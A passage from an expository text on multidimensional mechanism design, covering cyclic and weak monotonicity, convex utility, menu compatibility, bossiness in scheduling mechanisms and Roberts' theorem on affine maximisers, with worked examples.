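Designers have rarely used this general theorem to build a mechanism. Its condition compares types that may be far apart, and it involves cycles of every length. Archer and Kleinberg wrote in *Characterizing truthful mechanisms with convex type spaces* (2008) that they knew of only one mechanism in the algorithmic literature whose designers had enforced the cycle inequalities directly. Lavi and Swamy had designed it for scheduling on machines that need one of two known times for each task. Babaioff and colleagues added another in 2013, for a website that does not know how often users will click on an advertiser's various advertisements. Their mechanism handles only one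 advertiser, and it beats choosing an advertisement at random only if the advertisements' values differ enough.

### Truthful utility is convex

The convex curve from the single-number case also survives. Suppose an additive agent faces a menu whose entries are lists of shares x with prices p. An entry is worth $x \cdot v - p$ to type v. With two items, the graph of this expression over the plane of types is a flat, tilted sheet, whose slope in the direction of $v_j$ is the share $x_j$. An honest agent's utility U(v) is again the height of the highest sheet above v, and the highest of several flat sheets always forms a convex surface. A mechanism is truthful if and only if U is convex and the allocation is its gradient:

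$$x_j(v) = \frac{\partial U}{\partial v_j}(v) \quad \text{for every item } j.$$

Koutsoupias presents this as the direct generalisation of Myerson's lemma. At a crease, where the surface has no single slope, the allocation may be any subgradient, that is, the slope of any flat sheet that touches the surface there and nowhere rises above it. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, credit the version for several numbers to a 1985 paper by Rochet. The form also covers agents who are not additive. Any type can be written as a list of values, one for each outcome, and the "shares" are then the probabilities that the mechanism selects each outcome.

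To prove the converse, start from any convex U, let x(v) be its slope at v, and charge $p(v) = v \cdot x(v) - U(v)$. If type w reports v, it gets

$$w \cdot x(v) - p(v) = U(v) + x(v)\cdot(w - v).$$

The right side is the height at w of a plane that touches the surface at v. Since the surface is convex, the plane lies on or below it, so an agent with true values w who reports v gets at most U(w), its utility from reporting honestly.

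Rockafellar introduced cyclic monotonicity in 1966, before economists used it, to identify the slopes of convex functions. He proved that every cyclically monotone set lies in the subgradient of some convex function, the starting point of the survey *60 years of cyclic monotonicity* (2023). In mechanism design, that convex function is the agent's utility.

With one number, any share that never falls is the slope of some convex curve, which we can find by integrating. With two numbers, the two shares must be slopes of the same surface, and this is an additional requirement. Suppose a mechanism sells two divisible items to an agent whose values lie between 0 and 1, and allocates

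$$x_1 = \tfrac12 - \tfrac{v_2}{4}, \qquad x_2 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{v_1}{4}.$$

The shares always lie between ¼ and ¾. If the values change by $d_1$ and $d_2$, the shares change by $-d_2/4$ and $d_1/4$, so the sum in the weak monotonicity condition is $-d_1 d_2/4 + d_2 d_1/4 = 0$, and every pair of types satisfies the condition.

We can compute the utility of type (1, 1) by starting from type (0, 0) and raising one value at a time. If $v_1$ rises to 1 first, the agent's share of item 1 is ½ throughout, so its utility grows by ½. Raising $v_2$ to 1 then adds ¾, because the share of item 2 is ¾, for a total of 1¼. In the other order, raising $v_2$ adds ½ and raising $v_1$ then adds ¼, for a total of ¾. Honest reporting would require the same type to have two different utilities, so no payment rule can make this allocation rule truthful.

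The problem is that the shares rotate as the values change. *Lectures on maximal monotone operators* gives the simplest example of this, a quarter turn of the plane, which satisfies monotonicity for every pair of points but violates cyclic monotonicity for the three points (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0).

For smooth rules on convex domains, Archer and Kleinberg state the two requirements in terms of the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which $x_i$ changes with $v_j$. Weak monotonicity requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, so that no small change in values makes the sum negative. For the rule to be a gradient, the matrix must be symmetric. In the rotating rule, $x_1$ changes with $v_2$ at a rate of −¼ and $x_2$ changes with $v_1$ at a rate of +¼, so the matrix is not symmetric. The rule that gives a share of $\tfrac14 + (v_1+v_2)/4$ of both items meets both requirements,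 and charging $(v_1+v_2)^2/8$ makes it truthful. With one private number, the matrix has a single entry and is always symmetric, so only monotonicity remains.

Their main theorem also covers rules that are not smooth. On a convex domain, a rule is truthful if and only if it is weakly monotone for types close to each other and the utility changes add up to zero around every sufficiently small triangle of types. Small triangles are enough because any larger loop can be divided into them. When there is only one private number, the types lie on a line, so a loop has to return the way it came and the changes cancel automatically. This also explains why checking pairs of reports is enough in that case.

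On a convex domain, a rule is therefore truthful everywhere if it is truthful within a small neighbourhood of every type. It is also truthful everywhere if it is truthful on every two-dimensional slice, however many numbers a type has. So the main increase in difficulty is from one number to two.

### The regions for two items

If a rule selects from finitely many outcomes, the utility surface consists of finitely many flat pieces. The creases between them divide the domain into regions, one for each outcome. Suppose an additive bidder can get nothing for 0, item 1 for $p_1$, item 2 for $p_2$, or both for $p_{12}$, and each option is chosen by some types.

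Each border consists of types for whom the difference in value between two outcomes equals the difference in price. The border between "nothing" and "item 1" lies on the vertical line $v_1 = p_1$, and the border between "item 2" and "both" lies on the vertical line $v_1 = p_{12} - p_2$. The borders where the bidder gains or loses only item 2 are horizontal. "Nothing" and "both" can meet only along the falling diagonal $v_1 + v_2 = p_{12}$, and "item 1" and "item 2" can meet only along the rising diagonal $v_1 - v_2 = p_1 - p_2$.

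Suppose each item costs 2. The drawings, which are not to scale, show the regions when the pair costs 3 and when it costs 5.

```
Pair costs 3                      Pair costs 5

v2                                v2
|          |                      |             |
|  item 2  |      both            |   item 2    |    both
|          |                      |             |
|----------\                      |             /-----------
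|           \                     |            /
|            \                    |           /     item 1
|  nothing    \-----------        |----------/
|             |                   |          |
|             |   item 1          |  nothing |
+------------------------- v1     +------------------------- v1
```

When the pair costs 3, the diagonal runs from (1, 2) to (2, 1), and the regions for the single items do not touch. When it costs 5, the diagonal runs from (2, 2) to (3, 3), and the regions for "nothing" and "both" do not touch. When it costs 4, the diagonal shrinks to a point, and four rectangular regions meet at (2, 2). In *The Polyhedral Geometry of Truthful Auctions*, Joswig, Klimm and Spitz (2022) credit Vidali with proving that no other arrangements exist for two items.

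In scheduling, the same shapes are mirrored, because a machine gets a task when its time for that task is short. Koutsoupias calls the arrangement quasi-bundling if the "no tasks" region borders the "both tasks" region, quasi-flipping if the two single-task regions border each other, and task-independent if all four regions meet at one point.

The drawings also show how a bidder's value for one item affects the threshold for the other. When the pair costs 3, a bidder who values item 2 at less than 1 gets item 1 only if it is worth at least 2 to her. As her value for item 2 rises from 1 to 2, the threshold for item 1 falls from 2 to 1. When the pair costs 5, the threshold rises from 2 to 3 as her value for item 2 rises from 2 to 3.

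The discount makes the outcome sensitive to small changes. At a pair price of 3, a bidder who values each item at 1.49 gets nothing, and one who values each at 1.51 gets both. At a pair price of 5, crossing a border never changes the number of items the bidder gets by more than one. Joswig and colleagues show that a menu with this property exists for any number of items.

They also counted the possible arrangements for more items, each of which corresponds to a way of cutting up a cube whose corners are the bundles. If we ignore borderline cases and treat the items as interchangeable, there are 23 arrangements for three items and 3,706,261 for four, so listing them all soon becomes unmanageable even for a single additive agent.

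### When comparing pairs is enough

Weak monotonicity was not enough to guarantee implementability in the example with three types, where the domain had gaps, or for the rotating rule, which selects from infinitely many outcomes. But every weakly monotone deterministic rule is implementable if the number of outcomes is finite and the domain is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two of its types. Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues proved this for many convex domains in *Weak Monotonicity Characterizes Deterministic Dominant-Strategy Implementation* (2006). Saks and Yu extended it to all convex domains in a paper published earlier, in 2005.

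The theorem applies to additive and unrestricted bidders, and to unrelated machines whose tasks cannot be split, since any non-negative processing times are possible. A designer can therefore test monotonicity along every straight line through the domain, as if each agent had one private number, and ignore longer cycles.

A convex domain that contains r, s and t also contains their average, a type that values all three outcomes at 1. Whichever outcome the rule gives this type, the pairwise condition fails. If the rule gives it a, compare it with t, who gets c. Moving from c to a is worth 1 to t but 0 to the average type, yet the average type is the one that gets a. Similarly, the condition fails against r if the average type gets b, and against s if it gets c. On a convex domain, checking pairs that include the types in between is therefore enough to detect the bad cycle.

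Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues give a short proof of the theorem in *Supplementary Material for Monotonicity and Implementability*. For each outcome b, they define a region containing all types v for which v(b) − v(a) is at least ℓ(a, b) for every other outcome a. This region contains every type that gets b, so the regions together cover the domain. Each region is convex because linear inequalities define it.

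Suppose that some type v* lies in every region, as (2, 2) does when the pair costs 4. Since v* is in the region of b, v*(b) − v*(a) is at least ℓ(a, b). Since v* is also in the region of a, the same difference is at most −ℓ(b, a). Weak monotonicity implies that −ℓ(b, a) is no larger than ℓ(a, b), so the difference must equal ℓ(a, b). Let the price of each outcome be its value to v*. Any type that gets b values it over a by at least ℓ(a, b), which is the difference in price, so it never prefers a at these prices.

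Often no type lies in every region. When the pair costs 3, the regions for "item 1" and "item 2" are convex and do not touch, so a straight line such as $v_1 = v_2$ can separate them. Each side of the line has only three outcomes, whose regions meet at (2, 1) on one side and at (1, 2) on the other, so supporting prices exist on each side. With more outcomes, the proof repeats the cutting until every piece has a type common to all its regions. Each cut leaves pieces with fewer outcomes or with less overlap among their regions.

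It remains to join the pieces. Two neighbouring pieces each have a utility function, determined up to a constant, and we can choose the constants so that the functions agree along the cut. Take a type v on one side and a type w on the other. The straight segment from v to w stays inside the domain because the domain is convex. Along it, utility grows at a rate that depends on the allocation, and weak monotonicity ensures that this rate never falls. The total growth is therefore at least what the initial rate at v would give, which means

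$$U(w) \ge U(v) + w(a) - v(a),$$

where a is the outcome that v gets. The right side is what w would get by posing as v, so w has no reason to lie.

The proof also works for randomised rules that use finitely many different lotteries over the outcomes. For these rules, Ashlagi and colleagues determined exactly which domains allow the simple test. A domain in which types vary in only one dimension always does. In higher dimensions, weak monotonicity is enough for every such rule if and only if the domain becomes convex once its boundary points are added. (The statement treats types that differ only by the same amount added to every outcome as one type.)

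Their counterexample is a plane of types with a triangular hole. Three outcomes fill the rest of the plane like the blades of a pinwheel, and each border between them extends one side of the triangle. Every pair of types passes the test, but the required price differences do not sum to zero around the hole. Ashlagi and colleagues show that a version of this construction fits into every domain of two or more dimensions that fails their condition.

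Their result does not rule out that weak monotonicity is enough for deterministic rules on some domains that are not convex. One important example is the domain of gross substitutes, in which raising the prices of some items never makes a bidder drop an item whose price has stayed the same. Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy (2021), in *When is a monotone function cyclically monotone?*, proved that weak monotonicity is enough for deterministic rules on this domain, extending an example of Vohra's with two items. Their general theorem requires connected regions and a domain without holes of the triangular kind. It also requires that the most an agent could gain by posing as a distant type not exceed the total gain from a chain of lies between neighbouring regions.

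In some domains, checking pairs of types is not enough to establish truthfulness, but checking every cycle is unnecessary. According to Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy, Mishra and Roy showed in 2013 that checking cycles through three types is enough for agents with dichotomous preferences, who find each outcome either acceptable or unacceptable.

### A test for each agent

For a single agent, the taxation principle already gives all truthful mechanisms, one for each price list. Rochet's theorem adds a way to test whether a given rule is implementable, by checking cycles of types. The Saks–Yu theorem shows that checking pairs of types is enough when the domain is convex and there are finitely many outcomes.

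For several agents, only the test carries over directly, because all their menus must agree on the outcome. The rule must pass the test for every agent and every set of reports the others might make. Archer and Kleinberg note that designing one such rule is much harder than designing a separate truthful mechanism for each agent. In *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture for submodular valuations*, Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2019) call the Saks–Yu theorem elegant but not very useful for many agents, because it is hard to combine the separate conditions into one global condition. A designer can use the theorem to check a particular rule. But to prove that no truthful mechanism achieves a certain approximation ratio, a researcher has to rule out every mechanism that would pass the test, and the test does not list them.

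## What changes when several such agents compete?

With several agents, each agent brings its own weak monotonicity conditions, and all of them apply to the same allocation rule.

### The open problem

Take n agents with convex domains and finitely many outcomes. An allocation rule f is implementable if and only if

$$v_i'(a') - v_i'(a) \;\ge\; v_i(a') - v_i(a)$$

for every agent i, every list $v_{-i}$ of the others' reports, and every two types $v_i$ and $v_i'$, where $a = f(v_i, v_{-i})$ and $a' = f(v_i', v_{-i})$. The open problem is to describe explicitly all the rules that satisfy these inequalities at once. A solution would be a recipe with free parameters. Every choice of the parameters would give a truthful mechanism, and every truthful mechanism would come from some choice. When three or more agents compete for several items or share out several tasks, nobody has such a recipe without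 extra assumptions. Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling*, still call multidimensional mechanism design complex and poorly understood.

The word "explicit" is used informally here, and the model for an explicit characterisation is Roberts' theorem of 1979. Under that theorem, only affine maximisers are truthful on unrestricted domains with at least three outcomes, so one weight per agent and one bonus per outcome are enough to specify any of them.

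The inequalities only provide a test of whether a given rule is truthful. Carrying out that test is a separate problem even when each agent has one private number, and *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (2026) studies that case.

Checking whether a rule passes the test is easier than designing one that does. Suppose three agents each have ten possible types. The rule is then a table of 1,000 entries, one for each combination of reports. For each agent, the test compares 45 pairs of types for each of the 100 combinations of the others' reports, which makes 4,500 conditions per agent. Every entry appears in 27 conditions, nine for each agent, so changing an entry to satisfy a condition for agent 1 can break conditions for agents 2 and 3.

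Some researchers settle for describing fewer mechanisms. A list of those with a bounded approximation ratio would be enough to study how close a truthful schedule can come to the shortest makespan, because the makespan of any other mechanism is sometimes arbitrarily many times too long. Others change the domain. *A characterization of 2-player mechanisms for scheduling* (2008) allows negative processing times. A larger domain imposes more conditions, so fewer allocation rules satisfy them, and in 2019 Christodoulou and colleagues found truthful mechanisms for non-negative times that the earlier lists lack. For n machines and only two tasks, Kovacs and Vidali give a full list in *A Characterization of n-Player Strongly Monotone Scheduling Mechanisms*, but they assume a stronger form of monotonicity, payments that vary continuously with the reports, and decisiveness, which means that a machine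 can obtain any set of tasks with a suitable report.

### Menus that must fit together

When several agents compete, their choices from their menus must be possible together. Offering a single item to both Ada and Ben at a constant price of 5 fails because both may want it, so at least one price must depend on the other bidder's report. The second-price auction offers each of them the item at the other's bid. The seller can instead offer the item to Ada first, at a price of 5 whatever Ben reports. Ben's price is then 5 if Ada reports at most 5 and infinite otherwise.

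For one item, this idea extends to a recipe for all truthful mechanisms. Ada's price can be any function of the other bidders' reports. With everyone else's reports fixed, Ben's price can be any amount at least as high as every report of his at which Ada would win. Cleo's price must likewise be at least as high as every report of hers at which Ada or Ben would win, and so on through the list of bidders. Every truthful one-item mechanism arises this way, apart from ties and amounts that a bidder pays whether or not she wins.

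The recipe works because raising a price can only move a bidder from buying the item to buying nothing, and buying nothing is always an option. With two items, a bidder who finds one too expensive may switch to the other, which someone else may already have.

Suppose Ben is additive and his menu offers item 1 for 6, item 2 for 6 and both for 30. He takes item 1 whether he values the items at 10 and 8, which gives him a utility of 4, or at 16 and 15, which gives him a utility of 10. Ada's report is fixed, but her menu changes with Ben's report. When Ben reports 10 and 8, she also takes item 1, so their choices conflict. When he reports 16 and 15, she takes item 2 and there is no conflict.

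To move the first type of Ben to item 2, the seller must make item 1 at least 2 more expensive than item 2. But the second type values item 1 at only 1 more than item 2, so he also switches to item 2, which Ada takes when Ben reports 16 and 15. No prices give item 2 to the first type and item 1 to the second. The seller can charge 11 for each item, so that the first type gets nothing and the second still gets item 1, but then item 2 goes unsold when Ben values it at 8. Otherwise the seller has to change Ada's menu, which can create conflicts with other types of Ada. In scheduling, the mechanism cannot leave a task out, because every task must be assigned to some machine.

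The problem disappears if Ada's menu never depends on Ben's report, because she can choose first and Ben can choose from whatever she leaves. Compatible menus are therefore easy to find, but describing all of them is harder, since they include those in which each bidder's report affects the other's prices. In an auction, a designer may assume that the empty bundle costs nothing and that a larger bundle never costs less than a smaller one, because Dobzinski showed, as Ron and colleagues recount, that any truthful auction can be given payments of this form without changing its allocation. Even so, each bidder can face a different price list for each combination of the other bidders' reports.

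*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) calls this requirement menu compatibility and enforces it by computer. It trains a neural network to produce each bidder's menu from the other bidders' reports, with a penalty whenever the bidders' choices together allocate more of an item than is available. The penalty makes these conflicts rare but does not eliminate them.

When the menus give out the same item twice, reducing everyone's share to fix the problem can make the mechanism untruthful. Suppose Ada and Ben each choose an entry that gives them item 1 with a probability of 0.8, and the mechanism reduces both probabilities to 0.5. Ada's share then depends on Ben's choice, and Ben chose from a menu that depends on Ada's report, so she can influence her own share by misreporting.

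GemNet changes prices instead. For a grid of possible reports, it looks for the smallest price changes that make every bidder prefer some available entry to every unavailable one. It adds a safety margin large enough to prevent conflicts at reports between the grid points. The changes to a bidder's prices depend only on the other bidders' reports, so honesty remains optimal. A solution always exists, because high enough prices make a bidder prefer to buy nothing. Even for two additive bidders and two items, the search involved 548,866 yes-or-no variables before shortcuts cut the average to 28. Each run produces one compatible auction and does not describe the others.

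### Influence without any change to oneself

An agent can also change what others get while its own outcome stays the same. Suppose machine 1 always does task a for a fixed payment, and its report is its time for that task. Machines 2 and 3 compete for task b, for which they need $t_2$ and $t_3$ hours. Task b goes to machine 2 if

$$t_2 < r\,t_3,$$

and otherwise to machine 3. The factor r is 1 if machine 1 reports at most 10 hours, and 2 if it reports more.

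Let $t_2$ be 3 and $t_3$ be 2. If machine 1 reports 5, then r is 1, and task b goes to machine 3 because 3 is not less than 2. If machine 1 reports 20, then r is 2, and task b goes to machine 2 because 3 is less than 4. Machine 1's report moves task b from one rival to the other, but machine 1 does the same work for the same payment.

The mechanism is truthful. Machine 2 gets the task whenever its time is below $r\,t_3$, and the mechanism pays it that amount, which it cannot influence. Machine 3 gets the task when its time is at most $t_2/r$ and receives that amount. With r = 1, machine 3 receives 3 and gains 1. With r = 2, machine 2 receives 4 and gains 1. Machine 1 gains nothing from a false report, but machine 2 would be willing to pay for one.

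Weak monotonicity does not restrict such influence. If two outcomes give an agent the same tasks, it values them equally under every report, so both sides of the inequality are zero. The factor r could therefore be any positive function of machine 1's report, however erratic, and the mechanism would remain truthful. A description of all truthful mechanisms has to include all of these functions, as well as mechanisms with more tasks, in which machines 2 and 3 influence one another's rivals in the same way while competing themselves.

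On Roberts' unrestricted domains, an agent may care how the others divide the tasks. Moving task b between other machines could therefore matter to machine 1, and machine 1's truthfulness conditions would limit the move. In scheduling and most auctions, agents care only about their own share. In a 2019 paper, Christodoulou and colleagues give this as the main reason two-agent characterisations are so hard to extend to more agents.

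With two machines the effect cannot occur, because whatever one machine does not get goes to the other. It can occur with two agents in an auction where items may stay unsold. For example, Ada might never be able to win an item, while her report decides whether Ben's price is 6 or 8. If Ben values the item at 7, her report decides whether he gets it.

Economists call an agent with this kind of influence bossy, after work by Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein in 1981. Thomson (2014), in *Non-bossiness*, calls a rule non-bossy if no agent can change another's assignment by changing its own preferences unless its own assignment also changes. If this definition covered payments as well as assignments, the second-price auction would fail it, since a losing bidder can raise the winner's price by bidding more while still losing.

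Affine maximisers are non-bossy in Thomson's sense, apart from ties. Once an agent's share is fixed, its weighted value is the same in every remaining allocation, so the choice among them depends only on the other agents. The mechanism with the factor r is bossy, so no affine maximiser that puts positive weight on machines 2 and 3 can reproduce it.

Nath and Sen (2015), in *Affine Maximizers in Domains with Selfish Valuations*, study agents who divide tasks that can be split in any proportion. Each agent may attach any value to any share of its own, as long as the values vary continuously. With three or more agents, every truthful, non-bossy rule that can produce every allocation is an affine maximiser. The result also holds for two agents without assuming non-bossiness.

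They also give an example of a bossy rule for three agents and one task, which works without payments. Agent 1 takes the share it likes best. If it values that share at no more than some threshold, agent 2 chooses next and agent 3 gets the remainder. Otherwise, agent 3 chooses before agent 2. Suppose agent 1 takes half, agents 2 and 3 are each indifferent between shares of 0.2 and 0.3, and whichever of them chooses first takes 0.3. Agent 1 can then switch the result between (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) by changing only how much it claims to value its half.

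If the rule were an affine maximiser, the two allocations would need equal scores, because agent 1's value for its half counts equally in both. Suppose agent 3's value for a share of 0.2 now falls to zero. The second allocation then has the higher score, provided agent 3 has positive weight. But when agent 2 chooses first, it still takes 0.3.

Nath and Sen conclude from an example that their assumption is necessary. But their definition of an affine maximiser allows weights of zero, and if agent 1 has all the weight, every allocation that gives it its favourite share ties for the maximum. So the example rules out only affine maximisers that give agent 2 or agent 3 some weight. Nath and Sen are also unsure whether their theorem still holds if values must increase with the share or add up across tasks, as they do in scheduling.

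Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan (2003), in *Towards a characterization of truthful combinatorial auctions*, had already needed a stronger assumption for auctions, called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It allows the outcome to change from x to y only if some agent's difference in value between x and y has changed. The mechanism with the factor r violates this condition, since task b moves although no machine's difference in value has changed. Under the condition, they prove that truthful combinatorial auctions must be "almost" affine maximisers. With two bidders and a seller who must give out all items, every truthful mechanism can be taken to satisfy it.

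Even for one item, truthful non-bossy mechanisms are varied, and affine maximisers are only some of them. Mishra and Quadir describe these mechanisms in *Non-bossy single object auctions* (2014). If the mechanism must also treat all bidders alike, only second-price auctions with a reserve (minimum) price remain, a result that *Nonbossy Mechanisms* (2023) attributes to Mukherjee (2015). These results are explicit, but they cover only mechanisms that meet requirements beyond truthfulness.

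Bossiness also weakens the usual method of proving limits on scheduling mechanisms. Suppose a machine reports shorter times for the tasks it has and longer times for the tasks it lacks. Weak monotonicity then requires that it keep exactly the tasks it had. With only two machines, this determines the whole schedule, so a researcher can change one machine's times, then the other's, and know at every step who does what. The aim is to reach an input on which that schedule takes much longer than the best one.

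With three machines, the first change in times guarantees only that the machine whose times changed keeps the same tasks. The other two may have exchanged tasks, so the researcher no longer knows which times to shorten for the second machine. In their 2023 proof for scheduling, Christodoulou and colleagues call this a "major obstacle in multi-player settings".

### From two agents to three

If we had a complete list of truthful mechanisms for two machines, induction would be a natural way to try to extend it. Fixing machine 1's report in a truthful three-machine mechanism leaves a truthful rule for machines 2 and 3, because neither can gain by misreporting.

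But that rule can change with the report that was fixed. In the example above, if machine 1 reports 5, task b goes to whichever of the other two is faster. If machine 1 reports 20, machine 2 gets the task unless it needs at least twice as long as machine 3. Both are ordinary two-machine rules, but a list of such rules does not determine how the rule may vary with machine 1's report.

Fixing machine 2's or machine 3's report gives two more families of two-machine rules. All three families describe the same allocation, so they must agree on every input. A description of three-machine mechanisms would have to specify which families agree.

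In 2019, Christodoulou and colleagues connected two-machine rules in a special case. One machine competes with each of the others for a separate pair of tasks. Its costs are submodular, meaning that an additional task never costs it more when it already has more tasks. A two-machine classification, together with the requirement of a good approximation ratio, shows that the rule for each pair compares weighted sums of the times, but the weights might still depend on the times for all the other tasks. The machine with submodular costs takes part in every pair and must not gain by lying. They use this to show that the factor scaling one machine's times against the other's does not depend on those other times. This statement involves three machines at once, and they describe obtaining such statements as "the bottleneck for a complete characterization of mechanisms in multiplayer domains".

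The two-machine rule also need not assign every task. Suppose we fix machine 3's time for task b at 2 hours. With $t_2 = 3$, machine 2 gets task b if machine 1 reports 20, but if machine 1 reports 5, neither gets it because machine 3 does it. Machine 1 is therefore bossy even though only two machines remain. A classification cannot cover this rule if it relies on the second machine doing every task the first does not do.

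Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2020), in *On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*, use a classification with a milder condition. For every report of the second machine, some report of the first must leave both tasks to the second. They can guarantee this only by giving every other machine such long times for the two tasks that a mechanism with a reasonable ratio would never give it either task.

A three-machine mechanism can have a bounded approximation ratio even if the rule it uses between two of the machines does not. Suppose machine 3 has to spend 100 hours on a task that no other machine can do. Machine 1 could do a small task in 0.01 hours, but the mechanism gives it to machine 2, which needs 10 hours. Between machines 1 and 2, this schedule takes 1,000 times as long as necessary, yet the makespan for all three is 100 hours either way. A list of only the two-machine rules with bounded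 ratios may leave out rules that good three-machine mechanisms use, so Christodoulou and colleagues needed a two-machine classification that assumes nothing about the ratio.

The gap between two agents and more than two also appears in mechanisms without payments. *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations* (2026) studies how to divide items among agents whose values are random. For two agents, it settles what truthful mechanisms can achieve, using a 2017 result by Amanatidis and others that every truthful mechanism belongs to a known family of "picking-exchange" rules. For more than two agents, it gives mechanisms with an approximation of about 0.745, but it is unknown whether a truthful mechanism could do better, because there is no comparable description of all truthful mechanisms that could be used to rule this out.

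In scheduling, researchers can choose the inputs on which they test a mechanism. If all but two machines need an enormous amount of time for a task, any mechanism with a reasonable ratio must give it to one of the other two, so if one loses the task, the other gets it. Anastasiadis and colleagues explain that such inputs help to get past the obstacle even with many machines.

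## When is every truthful mechanism known?

Nisan points to two extreme kinds of domain where all truthful mechanisms can be described explicitly, even with many agents. Myerson's lemma describes them for single-parameter domains. At the other extreme is the unrestricted domain, where the designer knows nothing about an agent's values in advance. Roberts' theorem describes them there for any number of agents.

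### Roberts' theorem

Suppose that there are finitely many outcomes, at least three, and that an agent's value for each outcome can be any real number, whatever its values for the others. Suppose also that the allocation rule f uses no randomness and can select every outcome, given suitable reports. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that if f is implementable, there are a weight $w_i \ge 0$ for each agent, not all zero, and a bonus κ(a) for each outcome, such that f always selects an outcome with the highest score

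$$\sum_{i} w_i\, v_i(a) + \kappa(a).$$

Such a rule is an affine maximiser. The weights and bonuses do not depend on any report. VCG is the special case with equal weights and no bonuses.

Conversely, if all weights are positive, suitable payments make an affine maximiser truthful. When the rule selects a*, agent i pays

$$p_i = \frac{1}{w_i}\left[\max_{b}\Big(\sum_{j\ne i} w_j v_j(b) + \kappa(b)\Big) - \Big(\sum_{j\ne i} w_j v_j(a^*) + \kappa(a^*)\Big)\right].$$

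The bracket is the loss in score that the agent causes, and dividing by $w_i$ converts it into the agent's money. The agent's utility is then the score of the selected outcome divided by $w_i$, minus a term the agent cannot influence, so truthful reporting is optimal for the same reason as in VCG. Mishra and Sen (2018) note in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* that no other payments work, except that the mechanism may add to an agent's payment any amount that depends only on the others' reports.

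Multiplying all weights and bonuses by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every bonus, does not change the rule. With n agents and k outcomes, n + k − 2 numbers therefore determine the rule, apart from ties (for example, 13 numbers for ten agents and five outcomes).

Suppose that two agents have weights 2 and 1, and that three outcomes a, b and c have bonuses 0, 0 and 3.

| | a | b | c |
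|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's value (weight 2) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2's value (weight 1) | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Bonus | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Score | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Agent 1's price | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agent 1's utility | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Outcome a wins with a score of 10. Without agent 1, the scores of a, b and c would be 0, 6 and 7, so c would win. Choosing a therefore lowers the combined score from agent 2 and the bonus by 7, and agent 1 pays half of that, 3.5, which leaves it a utility of 1.5. A false report could change the outcome to b, where agent 1 would pay 0.5 for a value of 1, or to c, where it would pay nothing and get no value. Its utility would then be 0.5 or 0, both lower than the 1.5 it gets by reporting truthfully.

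Agent 2 pays nothing, because outcome a would also win without agent 2. Agent 2 would have to pay 8 to get b, which it values at 6, and 7 to get c, which it values at 4.

### A correction for ties

Roberts's statement that every affine maximiser is implementable is not quite correct. Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky (2012), in *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains*, give a counterexample with two agents. The rule selects agent 1's favourite outcome and breaks ties by choosing the one agent 2 likes least. This is an affine maximiser with weights 1 and 0.

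Suppose agent 1 values a and b at 5 and c at 0. If agent 2 reports 3 for a and 1 for b, the rule selects b, and if agent 2 reports 1 for a and 3 for b, it selects a. The outcome therefore switches from b to a when agent 2 lowers its report for a and raises its report for b. This violates weak monotonicity, so no payments can make the rule truthful.

The problem affects only agents with weight zero. At the prices above, two outcomes with equal scores give an agent with positive weight equal utility, so it doesn't care how the rule breaks ties, but an agent with weight zero may care a great deal. Carbajal and colleagues therefore require the tie-breaking to be truthful too. Once the reports of the agents with positive weight are fixed, the choice among the tied outcomes must be constant, a truthful rule with two possible outcomes, or another affine maximiser that gives weight to some of the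 remaining agents and whose own ties are broken in the same way. They call such a rule a lexicographic affine maximiser. The corrected theorem is that the implementable rules on the unrestricted domain are exactly the lexicographic affine maximisers. They credit a 1999 master's thesis by Rozenshtrum with the same observation.

### Why the scores must be weighted sums

Dobzinski and Nisan call Roberts' original proof somewhat "magical" and offer a replacement in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*. The argument below comes from Carbajal and colleagues, who modelled it on one of the proofs by Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan in *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*. It starts from the weak monotonicity of single agents and derives weights that all agents share.

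**All agents together.** Suppose f selects a, and the agents then change their reports so that every agent's value for a rises by more than its value for any other outcome. Then f still selects a. Roberts called this property positive association of differences. It follows from weak monotonicity if the agents change their reports one at a time. If agent i's change moved the outcome from a to b, weak monotonicity would require its value for b to have risen by at least as much as its value for a, but it rose by less.

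Let an agent's lead for a over b be its value for a minus its value for b. If f selects a for some reports, it cannot select b for other reports in which every agent's lead for a over b is larger. Suppose it did. Then take a third set of reports in which every agent's lead lies strictly between its two earlier leads and all other outcomes have very low values. Compared with the first reports, every agent's value for a has risen relative to its value for every other outcome, so f must select a. Compared with the second reports, every agent's value for b has risen relative to its value for every other outcome, so f must select b, which is a contradiction.

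To record how much support a needs to beat b, let S(a,b) be the set of lists $\alpha = (\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n)$ such that f selects a for some reports in which each agent i's lead for a over b is below $\alpha_i$. In the example above, S(a,b) contains the lists with $2\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 > 0$, and S(a,c) contains those with $2\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 > 3$, because a must also overcome c's bonus.

We do not yet know the shape of these sets for a general f, but we can show how they fit together. Given any list of leads for a over b, we can set the values of all other outcomes so low that f must select a or b. If f selects a, every list with larger entries is in S(a,b). If f selects b, every list with entries larger than the negatives of the original entries is in S(b,a). S(a,b) and the mirror image of S(b,a) therefore fill the whole space without overlapping, apart from a common border.

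If α is in S(a,b) and β is in S(b,c), then α + β is in S(a,c). The proof uses reports in which the leads for a over b are just below α, the leads for b over c are just below β, and all other outcomes have very low values. Outcome b cannot win, because a has beaten b with smaller leads, and c cannot win, because b has beaten c with smaller leads. So a wins, with leads over c just below α + β.

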